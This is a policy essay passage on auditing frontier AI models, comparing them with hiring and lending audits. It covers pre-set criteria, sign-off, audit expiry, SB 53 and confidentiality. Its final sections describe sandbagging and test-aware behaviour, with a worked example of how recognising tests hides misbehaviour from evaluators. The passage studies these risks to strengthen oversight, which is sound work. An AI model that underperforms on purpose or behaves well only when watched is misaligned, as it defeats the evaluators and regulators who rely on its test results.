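Even a precise estimate would not directly answer the statutory question of whether a model would materially contribute to mass casualties or enormous damage, because the volunteers attempted only one step. The team needs a biosecurity expert to explain how much that step matters. It also has to record whether the volunteers used the model with or without its normal safeguards, since a test without them gives a better idea of what could happen if they failed.

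### Lessons from hiring and lending

Frontier auditors can adopt the practice of setting the criterion before anyone sees the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and conditions for success in advance, as scientists do for some experiments. They also want auditors free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. Auditors can do both if the report separates the planned test from anything they added later. For the uplift trial, the plan would include the 10-point limit and the burden of proof. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on a comparable limit for lost accuracy, and that audit ended in an impasse.

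Someone also needs to be responsible for each judgement. The team in the uplift trial could divide responsibility as in a hiring audit, with the biosecurity expert judging how much the step matters. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results. A handoff record like the one for the résumé audit could list who is responsible for each judgement, and would show if nobody had interpreted an ambiguous sentence.

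Expiry dates matter even more for audits of frontier models than for audits in hiring. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to lapse after a material change. They suggest examining a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing each release or serious incident when it happens, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit, so the audit contract should define which changes do, for example any additional training or any new tool the model can use.

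### Where those lessons run out

A legal assessor in a hiring audit can consult more than fifty years of court decisions on disparate impact. SB 53, by contrast, has been in force for less than a year, and Nolan suggested that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might become its first test. The rules are also less stable, because a developer can revise its own framework in a way that an employer cannot revise Title VII. An opinion on compliance should therefore name the exact version of the framework and give a verdict under each plausible reading.

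Hiring software makes thousands of decisions, so an evaluator can count how many women advanced. Nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes that way, so evaluators have to test substitutes, such as one step of a dangerous task, and experts must judge how closely these resemble the real danger. A run of tests without a failure is also less reassuring, because it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A limit of 1% may be tolerable for wrongly rejected résumés but would be far too high for a failure that could kill dozens of people.

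Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes. New York City employers must publish the impact ratios from their hiring audits, but an evaluator may have to withhold the questions and answers in a biological-weapons test because they may be dangerous. California also exempts developers' incident reports and internal risk assessments from its public records law. A second audit team with access to the confidential material could do some of the checking that researchers did with the hiring audits.

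A frontier model may also behave differently during a test, which a résumé screener won't do unless somebody programs it to. Brundage and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms and so stays below a safety threshold.

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests on a model that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If the model recognises none of the tests, it will almost certainly misbehave in at least one. If it recognises 270, only 30 can reveal the problem, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour rises to about 21%. If it recognises all 300, the evaluator will see no misbehaviour. After a clean result in any of these cases, the evaluator would calculate the same upper limit of about 1% on the model's rate of misbehaviour, because the formula assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

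Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using realistic tasks that the developer has never seen. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to view the test questions or train on them without permission, and want level 2 auditors to look for sandbagging in the model's internal workings. None of these methods guarantees that a model has not recognised a test. Next to the 1% limit, the evaluator should state the assumption that the model did not recognise the test, and the legal assessor should keep that assumption in the conclusion.
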